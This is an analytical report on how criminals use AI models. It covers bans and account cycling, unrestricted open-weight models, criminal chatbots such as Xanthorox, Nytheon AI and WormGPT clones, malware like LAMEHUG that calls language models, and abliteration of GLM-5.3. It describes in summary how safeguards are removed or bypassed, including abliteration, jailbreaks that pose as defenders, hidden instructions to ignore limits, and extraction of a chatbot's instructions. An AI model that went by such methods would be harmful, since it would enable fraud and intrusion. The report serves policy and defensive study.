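Most of the advertisements stayed up after the retirement. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings in the study were still online, although five of the nine sampled services no longer worked. New customers could have gone on paying for services that didn't work, and an investigator who only counted listings would have missed the retirement. The DarkGPT name is also still in use. In 2026, Trellix found a service with that name in Russian Telegram channels. It gave customers three free questions before they had to pay, and nothing apart from the name connects it to the earlier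 service.

OpenAI had also removed models it had already surpassed, while continuing to sell better ones. For most customers, a Davinci model probably had almost no advantage over GPT-3.5. The episode is good evidence that criminals can do without an outdated model, but it provides little evidence about what they would lose if a provider withdrew its best model and left only weaker ones.

### What offenders do after a ban

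Banning an account is a much narrower measure than retiring a model, because the model stays available to other users and to the same offender under another name. This is why critics often object that bans only move criminals elsewhere.

Several cases support the objection. The account cycling that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in its May 2026 report lets attackers return to the same provider after every block. The same report describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to operate an infected phone. Its operators can send it a new Gemini API key remotely, without reinstalling it, so revoking one key would not stop it for long. Google says it has since disabled the assets connected with this activity.

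Other offenders spread their activity across several companies from the start. In a campaign that Google Threat Intelligence Group first observed in December 2025, criminals got ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to write instructions for fixing common computer problems, with a malicious command among the steps. They then published the conversations through the chatbots' sharing feature and bought advertisements to attract victims. A ban from any one of these services would have hindered them little, because the scheme needed clear instructions at a trusted web address, which all five could supply.

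Xanthorox comes closest to a case that outsiders can follow before and after a ban. In February 2026, Google said it had disabled all the accounts and projects it had identified as Xanthorox's. Months later, ThreatDown still listed Xanthorox among the storefronts that relied on legitimate technology companies. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* names xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies used by Xanthorox and three other tools, but does not say which tool used which company.

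Xanthorox may therefore have switched to another developer's model, or its operator may have opened new accounts with Google. Xanthorox may also have been little more than a website by then, as WormGPT was for months after it closed. The ban did not remove Xanthorox from the market, but there is no public evidence of how many customers it lost or how good the service was afterwards.

Lin and colleagues found 198 criminal chatbots on two websites, Poe and FlowGPT, and reported them to both sites in the autumn of 2023. Poe asked for the chatbots' names, while FlowGPT never replied. By March 2024, 38 of the 125 on Poe had disappeared, or 30%, compared with 10 of the 73 on FlowGPT, or 14%. If FlowGPT's figure reflects how many such chatbots disappear anyway, Poe may have removed about one in six. But the sites differ in other ways, and the researchers found no clear evidence that their reports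 had caused any removals. They also don't say whether the owners built replacements. Most of the chatbots remained on both sites, so weak enforcement did more to keep them available than any skill at evading bans.

The risk of a ban can also make a criminal service worse before any ban happens. Xanthorox's operator threatened to terminate the accounts of customers who used it to make phishing sites or copy banks' websites. Sancho and colleagues think the operator left out internet access for a similar reason, since Google might have noticed requests involving malicious websites. If they are right, Xanthorox's customers went without features because of Google's monitoring, even though the seller otherwise had good reason to offer them.

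Sellers of rival products also try to exploit interruptions. Markovic reports that Luciferus' seller markets it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, and that jailbroken versions of those models stop being useful once the developer fixes the gap. Customers would have little reason to pay $35 a month for a steadier service if they could replace a blocked one instantly and for free.

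Providers can only ban misuse they notice, and some offenders hide it well. HONESTCUE, a malware program that Google Threat Intelligence Group found in September 2025, used Gemini to generate short pieces of code that looked harmless by themselves. The malicious purpose became visible only when the malware used the code on a victim's computer. Kriminal was easier to recognise because xAI receives each customer's question together with the same hidden instructions, including an explicit order to ignore the model's limits. ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each of its suppliers sees only part of the operation, but this applies more to the hosting and payment companies than to xAI.

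Bans probably do little more than move established sellers elsewhere. These sellers have an income to protect, they can spread the cost of new accounts over many customers, and several already use more than one provider. It is much less certain that people who use a chatbot for a few scams will move elsewhere after a ban. Published cases make displacement look more common than it is, because people who return may appear in a threat-intelligence report, while those who give up leave no further trace. AI companies could correct for this by comparing payment details and reused hidden instructions across their records of banned accounts, which would show how many people banned by one company later appeared at another.

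## Tools that run on open-weight models

A hacker who loses access to a hosted model, or gets tired of its refusals, can switch to an open-weight model that no company can cut off. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports one such switch from the prompt histories that Cisco Talos collected from hackers' computers. The hacker gave up on a model with safeguards and moved to an uncensored version, which completed the task without question. Most hackers in these histories had little reason to switch, because hosted models usually complied once the user claimed to have permission.

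Researchers know much more about the supply of unrestricted models than about the people who use them. In the largest study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues searched Hugging Face for unrestricted language models, using data up to July 2025.

### Judging a model by its ancestry

Testing every model was not feasible. Hugging Face had more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install, so one machine would need at least 13 years just to install them. The makers' descriptions are also often incomplete, and many don't mention safeguards.

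Lin and colleagues instead traced each model to the models and datasets it came from. A model made by fine-tuning an unrestricted model on a dataset full of harmful answers is probably unrestricted too, even if it isn't labeled that way on its page. The researchers gathered 17,104 models, most of them by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", and 1,309 datasets connected with them.

A graph attention network, which is a neural network that works on such links, did the sorting. Each model or dataset starts with a list of numbers, *h*, that represents the text of its page and its stated ancestry. For each model *v*, the network calculates a new list from those of its neighbours *u* in the tree:

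*h′*(*v*) = Σ *α*(*v*,*u*) · *W* · *h*(*u*)

During training, the network learns both *W*, a table of weights, and *α*, the attention weight for each neighbour of *v*. A last step turns the new list into a probability that the model is unrestricted.

The network learned from 1,218 models labelled as unrestricted and 1,218 labelled as having safeguards. In cross-validation, its precision and recall were both about 99%, compared with 83% and 74% for a plain keyword search of the same pages.

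The labelled models were fairly easy to classify, though, because the unrestricted ones came from a directory of uncensored models or carried an "uncensored" tag, and the others came from established organisations that described their safety training. Models with vague pages are harder to classify. The network wrongly flagged Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has had safety training, because its page warns readers about unpredictable output.

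Lin and colleagues therefore tested some models directly. They randomly chose 12 models made by each of four methods and added the models these were built from, for a total of 106. They gave each model 55 harmful requests in 11 categories. The network had labelled 84 of the 106 as unrestricted, and the researchers concluded that all 84 labels were right. On average, these 84 models answered 69% of the requests without using any of 227 common refusal phrases, compared with 23% for the other 22. The figures were 89% and 30% for malware, and 79% and 25% for fraud.

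Only 48 of the 84 models were drawn at random, and only 12 of those were compressed copies, which make up three-quarters of what the study found. All 12 were labelled correctly, but that is consistent with an error rate as high as 22%. The test also measured the models' willingness to answer more than the usefulness of their answers. Two other AI models scored the answers for harmfulness, but the scores don't show whether the malware would have run or the scams would have fooled anyone.

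### Mostly copies of a few families

The network labelled 11,598 models as unrestricted. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, about 21 times as many. This probably overstates the growth, since a search in 2025 could not find models that their makers had deleted earlier. Most of the additions were also not meaningfully new models.

| Method | Models found | Harmful requests answered by the originals | Harmful requests answered by the result |
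|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 8,647 | 72% | 68% |
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 21% | 78% |
| Merging | 744 | 62% | 66% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 13% | 68% |

The percentages come from the small test described above. The counts add up to slightly more than the 11,368 models whose method the researchers could determine, so some models must be counted more than once.

Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The table shows that a compressed model is about as likely to comply with harmful requests as the original. Compressed copies make a model easier for criminals to run at home, but they don't add to its capabilities. If they made up the same share of models in March 2025 as in the whole collection, only about 220 of that month's 872 models were not compressed copies.

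Fine-tuning and abliteration, the methods that turned models with safeguards into unrestricted ones, account for at most 19% of the models whose method is known. Even fine-tuning seldom involves much training. The makers of 562 models explained how they had fine-tuned them. For 523 of these, they adjusted only a small part of the model, which takes far less computing power than adjusting all of it. They fine-tuned every parameter in just 27 and described their work as training for the other 12. If the makers who gave no details used these methods in the same proportions, about 110 models, or 1% of the collection, involved training a whole model.

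Almost everyone in this supply chain therefore depends on a company or research group that paid for the original training. Of the 5,294 models with a configuration file, which records a model's design, 86% used one of three designs: Llama (2,820), Mistral (1,158) or Qwen2 (553). The Llama count may include some models that took only the design from Meta, because other developers have adopted it. Known criminal tools draw on the same families. FreedomGPT used a version of Llama 2, the "hacking AI" with the leaked code used a Mistral model, and Sophos suspects that Luciferus runs on Qwen.

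If any one of the 11,598 models disappeared, a user could replace it with a near-identical copy or a close relative. The loss would have been much larger if Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had all kept their model weights private from the start. Even then, some makers would have turned to the other 64 designs in the collection.

Abliteration has spread since the study. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that removing safeguards has recently become much easier. Some of these are probably compressed copies, which Lin and colleagues counted separately, so the number of models someone actually altered may have grown less than tenfold.

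### What "unrestricted" includes

The study's definition also covers ordinary base models whose developers never added safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model in the collection. Companies and students use that model for many purposes.

The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million downloads in total, and the ten most popular models account for 47% of them. Seven of those ten are general-purpose models from Mistral or EleutherAI, and these seven account for 40% of all downloads. This makes downloads a poor measure of crime. In addition, one person can download a model many times, while a criminal needs only one copy to serve thousands of customers.

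Makers' own tags give a better idea of what the models are for. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models tagged for adult role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Much of this is lawful, since adults may write erotica and companies hire testers to attack their own networks. SC Media reports that Abliteration.ai openly sells access to altered open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, arguing that defenders need them to imitate attackers. Critics warn that others will misuse the service. Customers can use it through a web browser, so they don't need the expensive hardware that large open-weight models require.

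### What the applications offered

Unrestricted models are useful to most people only once someone builds an application around them. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications and could identify backend models for only 65, of which 52 used at least one unrestricted model.

Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52 applications. Fifteen offered uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual stories. Some offered more than one service. The study classes 43 of the applications as malicious, but that includes role-play and stories about adults. It also found that 78% of the role-play applications had characters that users could steer toward child sexual abuse, which is a much clearer case of potential crime. The ten hacking applications are the relevant group for fraud and intrusion, but they are too few to show which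 models hackers prefer.

The study's search of the code-sharing site GitHub supports the same conclusion. It found 229 open-source applications that used unrestricted models, and the researchers considered most of these applications benign. They classed 14 as malicious, of which 11 were for role-play, three were for stories and none was for hacking. Not all of the 14 were sexual. For example, the role-play application HitlerGPT imitated Hitler and produced hateful speeches.

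Of the 52 web applications, 41 used several models, and 37 offered at least one that was closed or had safeguards, such as GPT-4o. Customers who disliked one model could often pick another from the same menu. Licences did little to limit the choice of models, since 25 of the applications used models whose terms prohibited commercial use.

MythoMax-L2-13b was the most widely offered model, available in 18 applications. It is a 13-billion-parameter derivative of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The second most widely offered model, available in ten applications, had 70 billion parameters, and the third, available in six, was a version of Mixtral.

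### Why an old model stayed popular

MythoMax's popularity could mean that newer models add little for these users. Role-play requires good style and few refusals to continue the story, and a model can have both without being good at mathematics or programming. Operators who could offer GPT-4o still provided much older models.

Cost is another possible reason. A 13-billion-parameter model is fairly cheap to run, so an operator can let people use it for little or nothing. Customers had to pay for 87% of the closed models on the menus but only 59% of the unrestricted ones. The difference suggests that operators used unrestricted models partly to attract customers who would not pay for a better model.

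Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, renamed two small unrestricted models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other on Llama 3, so that users would not recognise them. Memberships cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and the more expensive ones included GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The operator used these models as a selling point, which suggests that customers valued them. But the memberships also included voice calls with the characters, so the prices don't show how much the better models were worth by themselves.

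Habit probably matters too. The study counted the applications that offered a model, not the conversations people had with it. Developers can add a new model to a menu without removing an old one, and they had more time to add a model from 2023 than one from 2025. Newer models also come in many competing versions, so the count is split among them.

Cost and habit are enough to explain MythoMax's position, so it is weak evidence that newer models add little even for role-play. It is even weaker evidence that they add little for malware, where a program either works or does not. Operators could settle the question for role-play by publishing which models customers chose when the price was the same.

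### Advice on criminal forums

Lin and colleagues also searched three criminal forums for the names of the models they had found. They filtered 16,106 posts down to 32 listings, which together named 61 unrestricted models. Twenty of the listings promoted applications. WormGPT and another product, NanoGPT, were both advertised as using GPT-J.

In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. These guides recommended 60 models. One included a script for a homemade version of DarkGPT, with several small models that could serve as its backend. A reader who followed such a guide would not need a seller and could try dozens of other models if one disappeared.

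The search could find only listings that named a model, so it would miss sellers who claim to have trained their own and criminals who quietly run a model at home. The count of 32 listings is therefore a minimum, and the 61 models are the ones people discussed, not necessarily the ones they used. The guides also don't show that many readers succeeded or were happy with the results, and the forum users Check Point Research studied were still complaining about local models in 2026.

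Taking the models off Hugging Face would inconvenience people more than it would stop them. The researchers found 3,826 of the 11,598 models (33%) on at least one of five other sharing sites, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Hugging Face had marked 17% of the collection as unsuitable for some audiences, but it generally reviewed models only after users reported them.

### Two criminal services

CyberScoop reports that products imitating WormGPT are usually built on open-source models, whereas Ciancaglini and Sancho found that the dominant business was reselling access to commercial models. The two imitators that Simonovich tested don't show which account is right, because one ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model.

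A forum user called xzin0vich advertised the Mixtral version on BreachForums on 26 October 2024. Customers used it through a Telegram chatbot, and its channel had about 7,500 members, though many may never have paid. Simonovich got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which told it not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". It also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, such as using two of its specialised parts, or "experts", for each piece of text.

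The instructions are the better evidence, since the seller had no obvious reason to name Mixtral in text that customers were not supposed to see. The technical details are less convincing because Mistral has published them, and another model could have learned them in training. Simonovich has high confidence that the backend was Mixtral but says only that fine-tuning was likely. If the hidden instructions alone changed the model's behavior, xzin0vich-WormGPT was a wrapper.

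It is also unclear who ran the model. Xzin0vich could have installed Mixtral on a rented server or paid a company that hosts it. Either way, no single company could have permanently cut off access to the model.

The operators of Nytheon AI ran several models themselves. In *Uncovering Nytheon AI*, Simonovich (2025) identified six from data he retrieved from the service. Five were given the same hidden instructions, about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which told them to comply with illegal requests.

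| Task | Base model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts | Llama 3.2 | Meta | 18.4 billion |
| Summaries and translation | Gemma 3 | Google | 4.3 billion |
| Reading images | Llama 3.2-Vision | Meta | 9.8 billion |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Reka Flash 3 | Reka AI | 20.9 billion |
| Code | Qwen2 | Alibaba | 1.8 billion |

The sixth was a nearly unaltered Llama model that kept its safeguards. Simonovich thinks the operators used it when they wanted to look legitimate.

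Nytheon AI's operators selected existing, freely available models, compressed them to run on ordinary hardware and put them behind one interface. The model for long texts was a version that someone had already published on Hugging Face as "uncensored". The operators released five updates in nine days, and most of the changes Simonovich describes were to the software around the models, such as voice input and connections to outside tools.

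With this arrangement, Nytheon AI depends little on any single developer. If Alibaba had never released Qwen2, the operators could have used another small coding model and kept everything else. Companies could still cut off the hosted services that processed speech and scanned documents, but customers would just have to type the text instead.

Nytheon AI may not have been very good. Its coding model had fewer than a third as many parameters as GPT-J, though it was newer and probably better for its size. Simonovich considers the model competent at simple scripts and standard attacks, but he gives no test results or customer numbers, so it is hard to tell whether criminals got more from Nytheon AI than they would have from a jailbroken commercial model.

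### Malware that calls an open-weight model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attachment contained malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. According to the team's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), LAMEHUG sent fixed task descriptions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and ran the commands the model returned. The commands collected information about the computer and copied documents, which the malware then sent to the attackers.

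Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL and reports that it had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The attackers were probably spies rather than ordinary criminals. CERT-UA links them with moderate confidence to APT28. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, describes APT28 as controlled by Russian special services.

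LAMEHUG reached Qwen, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access keys. Hugging Face could therefore have stopped a particular copy of the malware by cancelling its key, just as Google can with malware that uses Gemini. The malware did not carry its own copy of Qwen, which has 32 billion parameters and takes up about 64 gigabytes at the usual precision, far too much to slip onto an office computer. If Hugging Face had cut them off, the attackers could have installed Qwen on their own server, because its weights are open, and pointed the next version of the malware there.

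The attackers may not have needed a model at all, since a competent programmer could have written LAMEHUG's commands in advance, as malware developers normally do. Generating the commands during the attack may have helped the program avoid scanners that look for known commands, but neither CERT-UA nor Google shows that it stole more documents as a result. Many other coding models could have handled such simple tasks, so LAMEHUG probably depended very little on Qwen in particular.

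Other malware in Google's reports used hosted models for similar work. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google found in June 2025, used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It called Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY, the Android malware, called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both models belong to Google's faster and cheaper lines, so the malware's developers apparently didn't think they needed Google's most capable model.

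Google's cases probably make Gemini look more popular with malware authors than it is. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. That search would miss malware that uses a private copy of Qwen or Llama.

Billy Leonard of Google Threat Intelligence Group told Axios that his team worries about open-weight models because hackers may be able to weaken the safeguards on a model they have downloaded, whereas Google can add safeguards to Gemini. After finding PROMPTFLUX, Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it and trained Gemini to refuse such requests. Alibaba could not do the same for copies of Qwen already on other people's machines. Stronger safeguards might not have helped against LAMEHUG, because a request to list a computer's hardware or copy a folder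 of documents looks like routine system administration.

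## How quickly new releases are repurposed

A claim that criminals "repurposed" a model within days of its release may mean that someone published an unrestricted version, a seller built a criminal product on the model, a forum user recommended it, or investigators documented its use in a crime. An unrestricted version can appear within days. Known products and documented crimes usually come months later, and for many models nobody has observed either.

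People can also use a new model for crime without first making an unrestricted version or selling a tool built on it. LAMEHUG, the malware used against Ukrainian officials, came to light eight months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model it uses. The attackers didn't need an unrestricted version because the malware's requests to the model looked so routine, and spies have little reason to sell their tools on a forum.

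### Dates and intervals

Each interval in this table starts on the day anyone could first download the model. "Unknown" means no reliable public date exists, though the event may still have happened.

| Model and release | First known unrestricted version | First known criminal product or forum discussion | First documented crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, June 2021 | At release, since it had no safeguards | WormGPT, announced March 2023: 21 months | Unknown |
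| Llama 2, July 2023 | Luna AI, by the end of 2023: under 6 months | FreedomGPT, by the end of 2023: under 6 months | Unknown |
| Mixtral, December 2023 | Unknown | xzin0vich-WormGPT, October 2024: 10 months | Unknown |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | LAMEHUG, July 2025: 8 months |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | r1-1776, February 2025: 1 month (doubtful case) | Unknown | Unknown |
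| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | Unknown | Forum talk of jailbreaks, late June 2026: under 2 weeks | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3, about 28 August 2026 | By 8 September 2026: 11 days or less | Unknown | None publicly attributed by 6 October 2026 |

The 21 months between GPT-J's release and WormGPT's announcement are a poor measure of how fast criminals work, because there was hardly a market for criminal chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. WormGPT's maker announced his product about four months after that. The starting date is also easy to get wrong. Lin and colleagues date the appearance of GPT-J and 35 other unrestricted models on Hugging Face to 2 March 2022, but that is the day the site began recording creation dates. Counting from that day would shorten the gap to 12 months.

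For Llama 2, the only firm evidence is that researchers were testing FreedomGPT before the end of 2023. Luna AI, the unrestricted version of Llama 2 that FreedomGPT used, must have existed by then, but it and FreedomGPT may both have appeared much earlier. The Mixtral interval is also uncertain, because xzin0vich may have used the larger Mixtral that Mistral released in April 2024, which would shorten the interval to six months.

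It is even harder to tell how quickly criminals adopted DeepSeek R1, if they did. One of the most popular models in Lin and colleagues' collection is r1-1776, which the search company Perplexity made from R1 within a month of its release by training it to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. The study's method labelled r1-1776 unrestricted, but a model that answers questions about Tiananmen Square won't necessarily write malware. Researchers have also named DeepSeek as one of the models behind KawaiiGPT, a criminal tool that appeared in July 2025, but they haven't established which DeepSeek model it was or when the tool began using it.

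All the dates for products and crimes are dates of discovery. Someone may have sold a Mixtral chatbot in January 2024 that no researcher ever bought. If the attributions are right, the true intervals can therefore be shorter than those in the table, but not longer.

The table's figures of 21 months for WormGPT and under two weeks for GLM-5.2 measure different things, so they don't show that the time to criminal use has fallen. WormGPT was a product with paying customers, while the evidence for GLM-5.2 is conversation.

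The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The following week, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported, citing Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Some users had got it to explain how to get around its own limits, and others had found that they only needed to claim they were defending a company.

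Baker also gave a reason why crime may lag well behind such talk. Many of the AI-written exploits and malware that researchers had seen in real use were not very good, and Baker thought few criminals had the skill to use AI on a much larger scale, however much they wanted to. If that is right, the main delay comes after people know a model is available, and releasing unrestricted models faster would not shorten it much.

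Criminals may also use a model heavily without a criminal product based on it ever appearing. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own equivalents of the criminal chatbots, jailbreaks and stolen keys they used to buy. If many of them do, searches of forum listings will miss a growing share of criminal use.

### Why removing refusals takes days

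Andrew Arditi and colleagues published the finding behind abliteration in 2024. Other programmers have since turned it into automated tools, so users no longer have to understand the research. Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated models. Of these, 180 came with a reference to the script used to make them, and those references were to only six scripts.

Removing a model's refusals costs little, even when the model is very large. Researchers at Anthropic removed them from GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release, to see what it would take. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this took about 2,200 hours of processor time, worth roughly $4,400. The researchers estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Their modified version refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. A criminal would have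 paid $1,200 for four months of Xanthorox.

Only one person has to pay this, since everybody else can download the result. But running GLM-5.3 takes data-centre hardware, which most fraudsters do not own and would have to rent. More people can afford to run the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, as the equipment costs an estimated $5,000 to $15,000, according to *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, an essay by the programmer jyn (2026).

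Z.ai told the journalists Baptista and Chen that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring can protect the service Z.ai runs, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out. The training comes with the download, but abliteration can undo it.

For many purposes, criminals would not have had to wait for a modified version. The Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports how often simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in simulated tests. Two kinds of jailbreak worked on the original model in 64% and 92% of 50 attempts each, while using a version with its refusals removed worked in 100% of tests. If attempts are independent, someone using the weaker jailbreak would succeed at least once in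 three tries about 95% of the time.

The date of the first unrestricted version therefore doesn't reliably indicate when a weakly protected model becomes useful to criminals. Removing the refusals matters more for automated tools, which may send thousands of requests with nobody to rephrase the ones the model rejects. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight models are unsafe, but anyone with the parameters and a few thousand dollars can check its figures.

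### The versions of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and at first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai withheld the model's parameters for another two weeks. People began publishing modified versions within days of getting them.

The early example with the clearest dates is a version of GLM-5.3-Flash without refusals. On 4 September, jyn linked to this version and described the original model as released "last week", so the version appeared at most 11 days after the release. The group that made it said it refused none of the 320 harmful requests in a standard test.

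Abliteration AI, the start-up that openly sells access to altered models, was offering its own version of the full GLM-5.3 by 8 September. According to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company does not let customers download the altered parameters. It runs the model itself, so the product is again a hosted model, and the company could close the account of a customer who misused it.

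This is the fastest known case of someone building a commercial product on an unrestricted GLM-5.3, but the product is not a criminal one. Some of the company's customers may be criminals, but no public evidence shows this. The start-up's 11-day interval therefore does not measure how quickly criminals repurposed the model, and the date of the first criminal product is unknown.

Other makers published versions for anyone to download. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one advertised on its page as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed to have tested it by making it produce working ransomware, programs that record a victim's typing, and tools for guessing passwords. The maker of another version claimed that it refused 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within the range Anthropic's researchers achieved, though on a different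 test.

No independent party appears to have checked these claims. A low refusal rate doesn't mean the answers are good. A maker can damage a model while altering it, and a buyer or downloader would find out only by trying to use the malware it produces.

According to Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, 39 days after its parameters were released (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

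Thirty-nine days is too short to tell whether criminals will repurpose GLM-5.3. If it followed LAMEHUG's timetable, its first documented attack would surface around the end of April 2027. Still, the lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate, widespread harm, since a large wave of attacks would probably have left some trace of the tools used.

Lambert became less confident within the month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of newly disclosed software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. However, a disclosed flaw is not a crime, and defenders also use AI to search for flaws. The fact that AI helped to find more of them does not show which model was used, or whether criminals could have managed without GLM-5.3.

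### Whether removal by Hugging Face slows reuse

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An unrestricted model does not necessarily break this rule, because the rule depends on what the model was designed to do. Whether the same parameters are allowed could therefore depend on how they are described.

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In a study a year earlier, Lin and colleagues found 11,598 unrestricted models, but they also counted models without such a tag, so the lower 2026 figure isn't evidence that unrestricted models were removed from the site.

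In early October, five or six weeks after the parameters of GLM-5.3 became public, Hugging Face took down a version whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. On 11 November, the site still hosted another unrestricted GLM-5.3 from the same maker, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and the maker's unrestricted version of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1. It also still hosted rival makers' models for offensive hacking, including the one supposedly tested on ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

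Removing that one version probably slowed almost nobody, because anyone who wanted it could have downloaded a nearly identical version from the same maker's page. If Hugging Face removed it because of its name, the maker could have avoided the removal by choosing a blander name.

Removing every such version would do more, though how much depends on who wants them. A skilled group could make its own. The 2,200 processor-hours that Anthropic's researchers needed would take about a day and a half on 64 rented processors, if the work divides evenly. A fraudster who has never run a large model would struggle to use GLM-5.3 even with a perfect copy on the site, and would be more likely to buy access to a hosted service. Removal would most affect people who can run a large model but can't alter one. There may not be many of them for a model the size of GLM-5.3, but there are probably more for GLM-5.3-Flash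 and smaller models.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes roughly this argument for removal. He accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that this is different from handing the result to everyone. Many offenders are not determined, and a hosting site has a small success when one of them gives up after a failed search, although nobody would count such cases.

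Copies on other sites limit the effect. Lin and colleagues reported the unrestricted models they found to Hugging Face and the five other sites they searched. OpenCSG and WiseModel, which had only one of the models, said they would use the results to improve their services. Lin and colleagues do not say how many models any site then removed.

Most of Hugging Face's reviews start with complaints, which people can make only after seeing a model. A site that checked new uploads automatically could stop some of them before the first download. It could start with versions of the few models that are unusually good at hacking, which would take much less work than checking everything. Makers would respond by using vaguer descriptions or moving elsewhere, but this would make their models harder to find, so fewer criminals would get them.

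Hugging Face could use its download records to find out how well removal works, by comparing the version it took down in October with the similar ones it left up. If downloads of the similar versions rose by as much as the removed version had been getting, users switched to them. A smaller rise would mean that some people gave up or went to another site. The company has not published such a comparison.

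### The case for unrestricted models

Developers of tools that remove refusals object to the assumption that their users are criminals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of these tools and calls safety training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, the user decides what to ask and is responsible for the consequences.

An autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that this did not work, because they had to send the models large amounts of real attack material, which is hard to tell apart from a request for help with an attack. Boudier, who works at Hugging Face, advises companies to set up their own open-weight model before they need one.

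The experience is a good reason to let defenders use models that refuse less, but a weaker reason to publish unrestricted versions for everyone, since a company with a security team could alter a model privately or ask a provider for special access. Abliteration AI's arrangement would also serve many defenders without publishing the model's parameters. But a company that has just been hacked may not want to send the evidence to a start-up's servers, and special access can take time to arrange during an attack.

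Weidmann is probably right about most users. Much of the demand for unrestricted models is for adult role-play and other lawful purposes, and r1-1776 exists because people wanted a model that would discuss Chinese politics. The defence is much less convincing for a model whose makers advertise that it writes working ransomware, though a lawful tester might use even that to test a client's security. The same product can have both lawful and criminal customers. Lin and colleagues found people on criminal forums recommending a hacking assistant from a company that openly publishes models for offensive security work.

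Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody has. A few criminals among many thousands of lawful users could still do great damage with a model that is good at hacking, but they would gain almost nothing from one that only writes better erotica. A hosting site could reasonably remove the hacking model and keep the erotica model, even if their makers had used the same tool.

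## Image generators: fine-tuning for sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery

Criminals who use text models rarely train their own, because existing models can already write phishing emails. Image generators can draw people in general, but they lack information about what a particular private person looks like. Offenders who want sexual images of that person have usually had to fine-tune a model on photographs. The clearest cases of criminals making their own fine-tunes are therefore for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) and child sexual abuse imagery.

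### Why add-on files tie users to a model family

Most of these fine-tunes use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which the user saves as a separate add-on file. An image generator stores its parameters in large tables. For each table *W* that it adapts, the method adds the product of two much narrower tables:

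*W′* = *W* + *B* × *A*

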